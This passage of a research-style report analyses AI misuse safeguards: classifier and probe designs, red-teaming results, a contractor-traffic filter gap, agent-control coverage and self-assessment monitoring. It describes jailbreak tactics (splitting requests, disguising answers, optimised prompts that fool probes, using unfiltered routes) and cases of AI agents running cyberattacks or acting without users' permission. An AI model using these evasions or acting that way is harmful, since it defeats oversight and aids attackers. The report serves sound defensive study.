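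This version was practical to use, but the people in the bounty programme had attacked the strict prototype. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a week-long public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. After about 3,700 hours of attempts by 339 people, four participants had got answers to all eight, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. The conditions favoured the attackers because an automatic grader showed them whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a real product, it could have retrained the classifiers or investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them.

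### Checking the response together with the prompt

Further testing exposed two general weaknesses. Some attackers spread a request across pieces of text that each looked harmless. Others got the model to disguise its answer, so that a classifier that checked only the answer did not flag it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that such tricks also make the model less capable. One trick reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another reduced it to 49%. An attacker therefore gets worse advice, but the gap between the two reduced scores suggests that somebody could find a trick that weakens the model even less.

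The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and response together because a disguised answer is easier to recognise next to the request that asked for the disguise. It checks the prompt first, then rechecks the exchange after each batch of response tokens. The developers didn't need a new training method because their existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers, since a larger model now had to process the responses too.

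### What a cascade saves

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute required with a cascade of two text classifiers, where the first uses less compute and the second is more accurate. A flag from the first classifier triggers a second check instead of a refusal, so the developers could set its threshold low without annoying users.

The saving is easy to work out. Let the cost of running the accurate classifier on all traffic be 1. If the cheap classifier costs a fraction c of that and passes on a share e of the traffic, then

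total cost = c + e

In the 2026 cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the more accurate second one and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. The cascade therefore used about 43% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything (0.333 + 0.10 = 0.433). The first classifier accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute (0.333 / 0.433).

Making the lightweight classifier more selective would therefore save little compute. If it passed on 5% of traffic instead of 10%, the total would fall only to 0.383. Any large saving has to come from using less compute for the check that runs on all traffic.

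### A probe on the model's own activations

The protected model computes activations for every token anyway, so a probe that uses them needs no second language model. For the token at position t, let ψₜ be the list of activations from all the model's layers. The probe computes a score zₜ and turns it into a probability pₜ that the exchange is harmful:

zₜ = W·ψₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ)

Training sets the weights W and the constant b, and σ again converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

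A score based on one token is noisy, and a single odd word could stop a harmless response. During training, the developers therefore average the scores over a window of 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

In use, they replace this with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so that the software has to store only one number.

Another difficulty is that each training exchange has a single label, harmful or harmless, even though a harmful exchange often begins innocently. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one becomes dangerous. If the probe were trained to match the exchange's label at every token, training would push its score for the question towards 1 in the harmful exchange and towards 0 in the harmless one, and the probe would end up scoring the question 0.5.

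Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

L = Σ wₜ · ℓ(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

Here y is the exchange's label, and ℓ is the usual penalty for a predicted probability p of harm, which is −ln p if the exchange is harmful and −ln(1 − p) if it is harmless. The weight wₜ is large wherever the probe's score is high. The constant τ, set to 1 in the paper, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores.

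In an exchange with only three positions and averaged scores of −3, −3 and 2, the weights are about 0.007, 0.007 and 0.99, so the loss depends almost entirely on the last position. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is only 0.17, because the probe gave a high score once the harm appeared. With equal weights the loss would be 2.07, and training would push the probe to flag the harmless opening. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is 2.10, against 0.74 with equal weights. The weighting therefore penalizes a single confident false alarm heavily, which makes sense because one such alarm is enough to interrupt a user.

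The developers compared the probe with two text classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, setting each one's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of conversations in a public chatbot dataset. The probe let fewer attacks through than the smaller text classifier and almost matched the larger one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

### The final system and the attempts to break it

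In the final version, the probe checks everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Suppose the probe's score is 2, a moderate alarm, and the text classifier's is −3, a fairly confident "harmless". The combined score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a threshold of 0, the system would let the response continue. If the text classifier had given −1, the combined score would be 0.65 and the system would stop the response.

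The probe uses almost no compute, so the formula for the cascade gives 0 + 0.055 = 0.055. That is about an eighth of the 0.433 for the cascade of two text classifiers, and Cunningham and colleagues also report a roughly eightfold reduction. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added compute on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

Red-teamers attacked four systems in turn. For each, they had eight target questions about CBRN weapons and looked for one strategy that would work on all of them, for rewards that eventually reached $35,000. An AI grader compared their results with the answers of an unguarded model. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the unguarded model's score for detail. The red-teamers spent different amounts of effort on each system, so the developers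 report failures per thousand queries:

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
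| Probe with text classifier (final) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system went through 1,736 hours of red-teaming, and nobody got answers to all eight questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. It also had the lowest failure rate, but that rate is based on a single failure in 198,000 queries. At the oldest system's rate, that many queries would produce about 3.7 failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together failed 8 times in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the oldest system's rate. These results are fairly good evidence that checking whole exchanges helped, but only weak evidence that the final system is the hardest of the four to break.

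The conditions also changed between campaigns. Before testing the last two systems, the developers replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward, and began giving red-teamers sample questions with the grading criteria. The measure also excludes partial success, so an attack that got full answers to five questions would not count as a high-risk vulnerability, even though a particular attacker might need only five answers.

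The bounty programme has a more serious limitation, which Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Its participants made 569,000 queries to the system with a cascade of two text classifiers, and found no jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's on every question. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The result of a bounty programme therefore depends heavily on who takes part, and the developers report no comparable expert attack on the final version.

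In December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system in shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, recording its decisions without acting on them, to measure how often it would interrupt users. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of the 2025 system, but the older figure came from those 19 or so extra refusals. Anthropic's later implementation of the old design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and both intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. Refusals were therefore already rare before the probe was added, and its main benefit was the lower running cost. A shadow deployment also can't measure recall, because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges went unflagged.

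### Google's probes and very long inputs

Google published its own work on probes in the same month, January 2026. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings guided the probes Google now runs on its Gemini models. They mainly studied what happens when real inputs differ from the training data. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on conversations that became malicious over several turns and on prompts padded with code to an average of more than 900,000 tokens.

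| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Very long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Very long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Google's selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

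The simple probe caught most short attacks but almost none of the long ones, because it averages its scores over the whole prompt. If a harmful request of 100 tokens scores 5 per token and the 900,000 tokens around it score −1 each, the average is −0.999, almost the same as without the request. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but a million harmless tokens still outweighed the harmful ones.

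Kramár and colleagues solved this by computing weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeping only the highest. In the imaginary prompt, a window inside the request would score 5 however much text surrounded it. But taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely in longer texts, because there are more chances for one to occur. One variant, which used the highest single-token value for each of its scores, missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

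Training on long prompts also worked, but was 22 times as expensive. Neither solution helped much against multi-turn attacks, and the selected probe missed about a quarter of them. It also missed 42.5% of the attacks that another AI model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, working from the text, missed 20.7%.

Google's cascade applies two thresholds to the probe's score. The system lets through prompts below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model to decide. The best combination sent about 8% of prompts to the language model and had a lower overall error than either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide.

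These numbers don't transfer directly to Anthropic's probe, because Google's probes use activations from one layer and check only prompts, while Anthropic's uses all layers and also monitors responses. But Cunningham and colleagues cut off the exchanges in their probe comparison at 20,000 tokens, so their results don't show how well Anthropic's probe handles inputs of one million tokens.

### Why a probe and a text classifier miss different attacks

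Wording that makes one of Anthropic's two text classifiers mistake a dangerous request for a harmless one will often mislead the other. Both receive the same words, and Anthropic trained both on the same kind of synthetic data, starting from its own language models.

The training data is unlikely to explain why the probe's errors differ, since the probe had the same training material and its labels even came from a text classifier. The difference is in its input, which is the protected model's activations. To answer a disguised request usefully, the protected model has to represent what the request really means, and that meaning may leave traces in the activations even where a smaller, separate model fails to decode the text. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly on Anthropic's system.

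The red-teaming exchanges provide evidence that the errors do differ. Cunningham and colleagues ranked the exchanges by each classifier's score and found that the larger text classifier's ranking agreed more with the smaller text classifier's than with the probe's. Combining the probe with the larger text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, and used less compute. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used for the comparison, so the reported gains are probably a little too high.

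Rankings don't show how often both layers miss the same attack. Yang, whose gates for AI agents appeared in the first section, offers a more direct measure. If two layers together miss a share P of harmful cases, and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates, then the pair is worth

n = ln P / ln g

independent layers. The two AI judges that each missed 10.5% and together missed 5.2% come to 1.3 layers. Across all the pairs, two judges were worth between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, and a judge with a set of fixed rules between 1.8 and 2.1. Those rules, like a probe, work very differently from a language model that judges text. Nobody has published the same figure for Anthropic's probe and text classifier.

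Less correlated errors also help only while the probe itself keeps working. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained a small probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B that scored 83.5 on the Aegis 2.0 benchmark, against 77.3 for Llama Guard 3, but they did not test it against attackers. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, placed seven safeguards around an older open model, Vicuna-7B, and used an automated search to optimise prompts against each one. A probe on the middle layer caught 89% of plain harmful requests but none of the 100 optimised prompts, because the search had moved the probe's scores into the range of harmless text. A text-based guard model blocked 96% of the prompts optimised against it.

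Alotaibi and Ahmed's search could calculate the probe's score for every candidate prompt, which Anthropic's customers can't do. The same type of probe on a different model, Llama-2-7b-chat, also caught 49% of the optimised prompts. Still, the experiment shows that working on a model's internals doesn't by itself make a probe hard to fool. They also attacked six of the safeguards as one system, leaving out the guard model. Testing the safeguards separately had suggested that attacks would succeed on 47% of harmful requests, but they succeeded on 57% against the combined system.

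### Other subjects, later attacks and unprotected routes

Anthropic's red-teamers tried to get answers about CBRN weapons, so the failure rates they measured don't apply to fraud, cyberattacks or self-harm. The developers could write a constitution for any of these, but the error rates might be much worse. In Google's tests, the selected probe flagged 6.7% of short, legitimate security questions that resembled attacks, compared with 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. Sharma and colleagues also found that their classifiers raised refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions than for general traffic. A chemist may therefore get considerably more refusals than the average of one in 2,000.

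Attackers also keep working after a test ends. In mid-2026 someone found a jailbreak for Anthropic's later model Claude Fable 5 that prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". The developers already knew about this technique when they built the classifier, so the figure gives little idea of how well the classifier will block the next one. This is one reason Anthropic also has Claude assess conversations after it has responded. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as an additional layer.

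Even an accurate classifier depends on the software around it. During the first bounty programme, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier had flagged the response. In a separate failure, some contractor traffic bypassed Anthropic's biological-weapons filters entirely for eleven months.

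## Eleven months in which Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on contractor traffic

AI developers pay contractors to converse with their models and compare the answers, then use those comparisons in training. Anthropic released its first models with biological-weapons classifiers in May 2025, but the classifiers did not screen traffic from the platforms these contractors use until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in section 4 of its August 2026 Risk Report, part of a series in which the company rates the chance that its models will contribute to a catastrophe. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges.

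That is an average of about 2,660 exchanges per person, and the vast majority of contractors could hold open-ended conversations instead of just rating a fixed set of answers. Anthropic expects that a non-expert who wanted to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and the platforms allowed that much use.

The models' safety training did not depend on the classifiers, so the models may still have refused a contractor who asked for help with a weapon. But Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 Risk Report that publicly known jailbreaks can defeat the refusals of most current models unless classifiers also protect them.

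### One setting controlled both blocking and logging

When one of these classifiers flags an exchange, the system normally stops the response and records the flag for later review. Anthropic had a setting, meant only for internal use, that switched off the blocking. This setting was on for the contractors' traffic, so the system treated 50,000 outside workers like Anthropic's own staff.

The setting also meant that flagged traffic, in Anthropic's words, "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". The only way to find a dangerous exchange afterwards was to go back to the raw transcripts.

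If the setting had switched off only the blocking, the classifiers would still have recorded everything they would have stopped, as they did in Anthropic's shadow deployment of December 2025. Flags from the contractor platforms might have alerted somebody within days.

Users are also unlikely to report that a filter is off, because everything seems to work well. They complain when a filter blocks too much, because it keeps them from doing their work.

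### Who had vetted the contractors

Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors. Anthropic wrote that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is its label for the less demanding of two threats, in which people with basic technical training try to make a known chemical or biological weapon. In a footnote, Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

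Throughout this time, contractors could get unfiltered access without asking for it, while Anthropic manually vetted customers who requested the same access. In November 2025, it began granting exemptions from the classifiers within large organisations only to individual employees who could show that they needed one.

### What the later review could find

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that a person had sent through the platforms in those eleven months and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from authorised red-teaming. People read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an engineering blog post, reports that the reviewers found no misuse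 that had given an attacker usable help.

Anthropic could do the review only because it had kept the transcripts, and no human team could have read 133 million exchanges. The review is also good evidence that no attacker asked openly and often. If Sonnet 5 had only a 50% chance of flagging each harmful conversation, and those chances were independent, someone who had ten such conversations would avoid being flagged about one time in a thousand.

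Sonnet 5's errors on different requests may not be independent, because a person who disguised every request in the same way could mislead the model every time. The model also examined only the human side of the conversations, so it could easily miss an innocent-looking question that drew a dangerous answer. The number of flags doesn't measure the model's recall. Anthropic would need to estimate that by planting known harmful conversations among the transcripts and counting how many the model found.

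The review is weakest for red-teamers, because their job was to ask for dangerous information and a real attacker among them would have produced transcripts that looked like everyone else's. Even if all 30 sampled transcripts came from the 378 that the model had flagged, an attacker who produced ten of the flagged transcripts would have had about a 43% chance that nobody read any of them. Anyone who did read one would still have had to guess the person's intent from a conversation that the job required. Anthropic names red-teaming in a footnote as the likely way in for an attacker, so a larger human review would have been most useful for this group.

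### What earlier safety reports had said

Anthropic published several safety documents during these eleven months. In the first, a May 2025 report on the new safeguards, Anthropic promised to "continually monitor" whether they remained sufficient. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covered a different risk, that the models might act harmfully on their own, and rated it very low.

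The February 2026 report dealt directly with biological weapons and rated the risk from Anthropic's models "very low but not negligible". It listed people who could use the models without the classifiers but did not include the 50,000 contractors. The list covered up to 10,000 exemptions for a life sciences company, a separate government product for users with US security clearances, and other exemptions for "a few hundred total users".

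Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that a period without working output classifiers would be somewhat worse than one in which a universal jailbreak was publicly available. It added, "We expect such events to be rare." It had earlier estimated that effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in five to ten. When the report appeared, the classifiers had been off on the contractor platforms every day for about nine months.

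Anthropic had checks that might have caught this. It periodically listed its deployed models and the products through which people reached them. It also sent identical test prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own platform to check that the classifiers blocked the same content on each. This could reveal a filter that had failed on one cloud. But the contractors' traffic differed from ordinary traffic by a setting, and the classifiers would have worked normally on a test prompt sent without it. Anthropic had meanwhile given less priority to monitoring conversations afterwards, because it had not found the results "actionable enough to prioritize".

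Outside reviewers were not checking which traffic the classifiers ran on. The evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, and had earlier reviewed the sabotage report. US and British government testers studied the biological-weapons classifiers, and Anthropic credits them with finding several weaknesses before and after deployment, but they were trying to defeat classifiers that were already running.

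Constantin gives April 2026 as the end of the gap but does not explain how Anthropic discovered it. A news summary on Webull reports that the company has fixed the problem, that there is no evidence of misuse, and that the company acknowledges similar gaps might exist elsewhere. Anthropic also corrected its February rating from "very low" to "low". No outsider has audited this new assessment. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to request an external review of the August report but did not use it.

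The worry about similar gaps is reasonable, because the August report describes others. In one, a small number of contractors obtained a key that let them converse with Claude Mythos Preview without restrictions. In another, filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of the training data were misconfigured, and nobody noticed for several generations of models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes steps Anthropic has since taken on a related problem, including wider monitoring of its internal AI agents and new controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

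### Coverage and recall

Red-teamers who test a classifier send all their queries through it, so the recall they measure would be the same whether the classifier ran on all of a company's traffic or a tenth of it. Anthropic's red-teaming results could therefore be accurate even though the contractor platforms had no filter.

The protection that a whole service gets depends on both quantities. If c is the share of harmful requests that arrive by routes where the classifier runs, and r is its recall on those routes, then

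share of harmful requests caught = c · r

If a classifier has 95% recall but 20 of every 100 harmful requests arrive by an unfiltered route, it catches 76 of the 100 (0.80 × 0.95). Raising recall to 99%, which might take months of research, would increase this to about 79. Extending the existing classifier to the unfiltered route would increase it to 95.

The value of c can also change quickly, because attackers choose their route. A platform that carries 1% of a company's traffic may carry most of the harmful requests once people learn that it has no filter. Mowshowitz says that if someone told him they had got past the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that they had gone around them rather than found a jailbreak.

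A log with no flags may mean that nobody sent anything harmful or that the filter is off. The simplest way to tell is to send a harmful test prompt along each route at regular intervals, using the same account types and settings as real users, and confirm that the filter blocks and records it. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends such tests. It also recommends keeping the log separate from the switch that controls blocking, and automatically comparing the number of requests that enter a system with the number that its safeguards have recorded. On the contractor platforms, that comparison would have shown millions of exchanges, none of them recorded by the safeguards.

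These tests check only the routes that someone has listed. The February risk assessment did not cover the contractor platforms, so tests based on it would have missed them too.

### Measuring coverage for AI agents

Listing the routes is harder for AI agents, because they can open files, start programs and contact other computers as well as produce text. Companies install controls that check these actions against a policy, but a control can check only the actions that pass through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) presents a way to measure which actions pass through a control.

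They first listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. An agent might send a request to a tool over the web, for example, or start a background program that keeps running after the original task has ended. They then worked out which paths a control could check from each of eight positions. The narrowest is a gateway, a checkpoint between the agent and its web-based tools. The widest is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles nearly every file and network operation on the computer. Four of the eight positions show the range:

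| Position of the control | Paths checked | Paths blocked outright | Depends on the set-up | Paths missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway for web-based tools | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Gateway for all tools, with other network access closed | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Permission checks in the agent's own software | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No position outside the kernel covers five of the 15 paths, including the background program, so no combination of gateways and permission checks covers them either. Most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified use the positions with narrower coverage.

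To test these predictions, they ran real controls, including one from Microsoft, on a fixed set of 15 actions. They replayed the actions from a script, without a language model, so that every run was identical. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened on the computer. They compared the sensor's record with the control's log to classify each action as checked, bypassed or prevented. An action that appeared in the sensor's record but not in the control's log had bypassed the control.

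Before each run, the software also attempted an action that the policy had to forbid. The run went ahead only if the control blocked the action and logged the block. Anthropic's contractor platforms would have failed both checks on the first day.

In testing, the kernel-level control covered much less than the table suggests. It checked only 7 of the 15 actions, missing all seven tool requests and one network message, because the product monitored only some kinds of kernel operation. A gateway combined with the agent's own permission checks covered all seven tool requests but missed the other eight actions. Adding the kernel-level control to that combination should therefore cover 14 of these 15 actions, though Toyoda and colleagues did not test this.

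They do recommend combining a kernel-level control with one closer to the agent, and coverage is only one reason. A kernel-level control can detect that a program opened a certain file, but not which tool requested it or why. A guard model needs the full text of a request to judge it, and a gateway has that text, but only for the few paths that pass through the gateway.

The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the predictions for the other 11 are based on analysis of the designs. "Checked" means only that an action reached a control. A control that approved everything would get the same coverage score as one that made every decision correctly, so an operator has to measure recall separately.

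## Detecting misuse after release: Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring

Some misuse is visible only across several conversations, so a classifier can miss it even if it runs on every route to a model. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore also monitor what accounts do over days or weeks.

### Misuse that shows only across conversations

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. It traced the activity to a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, and disclosed the case that November. The attackers tried to break into roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. According to Zhang and colleagues, Claude carried out most of the operation on its own.

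Anthropic took about ten days to work out the full extent of the campaign. During that time it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It did not explain in its announcement which signal first alerted it. Monitoring ended the campaign, but only after the attackers had broken into some organisations.

Individual steps in a campaign like this can look like ordinary work. Companies scan their own networks for weaknesses all the time, and a request for help with one scan reveals little about who owns the network. If a group of accounts scans thirty unrelated organisations, an innocent explanation is much less likely.

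Other kinds of misuse also become clearer when someone looks at many requests together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, a help page from June 2026, mentions attackers who keep trying until one attempt succeeds. Each failed attempt may look like a clumsy question until someone sees hundreds from the same account. A thief with a company's stolen login might send requests that would be normal for another customer and stand out only against that company's usual activity. In a romance scam, each message may be harmless by itself, and the sign of misuse is that a script is sending thousands of them.

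### Investigations and threat reports

Anthropic explained in 2025 that if a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, software can change how Claude answers by adding instructions to the system prompt. Staff can also warn the account holder, and they close the account in severe cases.

Its investigators also look for misuse that the classifiers missed. They compare an account's activity with typical use, check it against outside data on known threats, and follow the social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums where attackers operate.

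Anthropic publishes some of the misuse it finds in threat-intelligence reports. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) describes the September 2026 report, the third since March 2025, which covers cases found between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases involved actors ranging from spyware vendors to state-sponsored groups spreading propaganda. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

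Another case shows how hard it can be to judge intent. Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic acknowledged that such research could lead to better vaccines as well as a more dangerous virus. The applicant may have been a legitimate scientist, but that would be hard to tell from the application alone.

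The Associated Press (2026) reported that Anthropic said it had blocked all the malicious activity it identified and had shared information with governments and other companies. This claim doesn't cover activity that Anthropic failed to identify. The company chose the cases because they were notable and new, so they don't show how common misuse is or how much of it the investigators find.

Only one of the published cases involved Anthropic's newer Fable or Mythos-class models. It was a covert distillation campaign, an attempt to copy a model's abilities into another model. The stronger safeguards on these models may explain why there weren't more, but Fable 5 had also been available for less than three months when the period ended, and some misuse may have gone unnoticed.

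### How self-assessment works

In October 2026, Anthropic described a newer way to find conversations worth investigating, which it had been using since June. In self-assessment, Claude evaluates each conversation right after it responds. Software appends a short instruction, along the lines of asking Claude to reflect on whether the conversation was safe, and Claude fills in a small form:

- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
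- what kind of harm it involves
- how high a priority it should have for human review
- whether Claude refused
- a one-sentence explanation of the assessment

The Chinese news site 凤凰网's report *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) adds that users never see this exchange. The software also leaves it out of the rest of the conversation, so it can't influence Claude's later answers.

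The method requires little extra computation because the server has already processed the conversation. A language model computes intermediate numbers for every token and uses them again for each later token. The server keeps these numbers in memory, in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. When Claude finishes a response, the cache already covers the entire conversation.

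Suppose a conversation is 20,000 tokens long, the instruction takes 50 tokens and the completed form takes 10. A separate language model would process all 20,000 tokens plus the rules it applies, while self-assessment would process only 60 new ones. On real traffic, self-assessment added less than 2% to the computing power needed to run the model, according to 凤凰网, while some separate classifiers add nearly a quarter.

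Anthropic trained Claude for this in two stages. In the first, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, worked through the full safety rules and wrote an example assessment of each conversation, which Claude learned to imitate. The developers computed the training loss only on the assessment at the end, not on the user's messages or Claude's response, so Claude learned to assess harmful conversations without learning to produce them.

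The second stage was reinforcement learning. Claude wrote its own assessments and got a score based on six criteria:

- whether the form had the correct format
- whether Claude had correctly identified a violation
- whether it had chosen the right category of harm
- whether it had chosen the right subcategory
- whether it had correctly recorded a refusal
- how close its priority score was to the teacher's

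The teacher worked from the full rules, but Claude learns to reach similar verdicts from a short instruction. This saves computing power on every conversation, though a major change to the rules probably requires more training. An administrator can add smaller exceptions to the instruction. For example, if the administrator states that a team has permission to look for vulnerabilities in a particular open-source system, Claude stops flagging work on that system but still flags attacks on others.

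### From flagged conversations to suspicious accounts

Every night, software groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in one day to Anthropic's safety team. Grouping helps because false alarms on single conversations are common, but an account is much less likely to have several.

A simple calculation gives an idea of the effect. Suppose each account has 20 conversations a day, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations and catches 78% of harmful ones. One kind of account is entirely harmless. The other has five harmful conversations among its 20. If errors are independent, and we count only correct flags for the misusing accounts, the results depend on how many flags it takes to trigger a review:

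| Flags needed in a day | Harmless accounts sent for review | Misusing accounts sent for review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 92.6% |
| 4 | 0.004% | 69.6% |

Requiring three flags instead of one reduces the number of harmless accounts sent for review by a factor of about 180, and the system still catches more than nine in ten accounts engaged in misuse.

In practice, a security researcher may trigger the same false alarm every day, so the errors aren't independent. A business with 100,000 harmless conversations a day would get about 1,000 false flags, so for large customers the system would have to consider the share of conversations flagged or their priority instead of a simple count. Someone who spreads five harmful conversations over five accounts gets at most one correct flag on each. Investigators would then have to find something else that connects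 the accounts, which is one reason they study patterns of activity as well as text.

### How much it catches

Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger classifier. At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the classifier marked as possible misuse. It caught 94% of the high-priority conversations.

These percentages measure agreement with a stronger AI classifier, which also makes mistakes, and nobody knows how many harmful conversations both systems missed. If 100 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier catches 80 of them, self-assessment catches about 62 of those 80. It might catch all of the other 20 or none of them, so its true recall could be from 62% to 82%. Some of its supposed false positives may be real misuse that the stronger classifier missed.

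The comparison may also overstate how well self-assessment works. Claude learned from the verdicts of a stronger model applying written rules, and the test measured it against a stronger model working from a prompt. If the model used for training and the one used for testing share a blind spot, Claude could have learned it without scoring lower on the test. 凤凰网 lists the training model's blind spots among the method's limitations. An independent test would use conversations labelled by human experts, including a sample that neither system had flagged.

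At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment would flag about 100,000 harmless conversations in the earlier example of 10 million conversations, 100 of them harmful. That is far too many for people to review. The rate would also be far too high for blocking, since Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block only about one request in 2,000. It is acceptable here because a flag doesn't interrupt anyone, and the priority scores and nightly grouping reduce the number of cases people review.

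Results depend heavily on the size of the model. Anthropic tested four sizes at a 1% false-positive rate, and the smallest had a recall of about 16% and the largest 96%. The second figure is higher than Fable 5's 78%, so it must come from a different model or a different set of conversations. Self-assessment should therefore improve as models do, but it offers little protection on a small model. A larger model could assess the small model's conversations, but it would lose most of the savings because it can't use the small model's cache and would have to process the conversations from the beginning.

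Anthropic also tested whether Claude could recognise harms missing from its training for the task. It removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud, and recall on the missing subject hardly fell. Recall for fraud ranged from 80% to more than 90%. Claude had presumably learned what fraud was in its general training and needed only to learn how to report it. A small probe has no such background knowledge, so it can detect only what its labelled examples cover.

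The strongest evidence for self-assessment is that it has found misuse Anthropic's other tools had missed. In one investigation, it found that a single customer using Claude through its programming interface had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. Anthropic reported the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September 2026, self-assessment led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code to write scripts for large-scale "pig-butchering", a fraud in which criminals win victims' trust and then persuade them to make fake investments. It has also flagged distillation attempts and AI agents that acted without their users' permission.

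The child abuse case is encouraging but also alarming, because if one customer could commit 100,000 violations without any other safeguard detecting them, the older methods had a large gap. These discoveries don't establish a detection rate, but they show that self-assessment makes different errors from the other safeguards.

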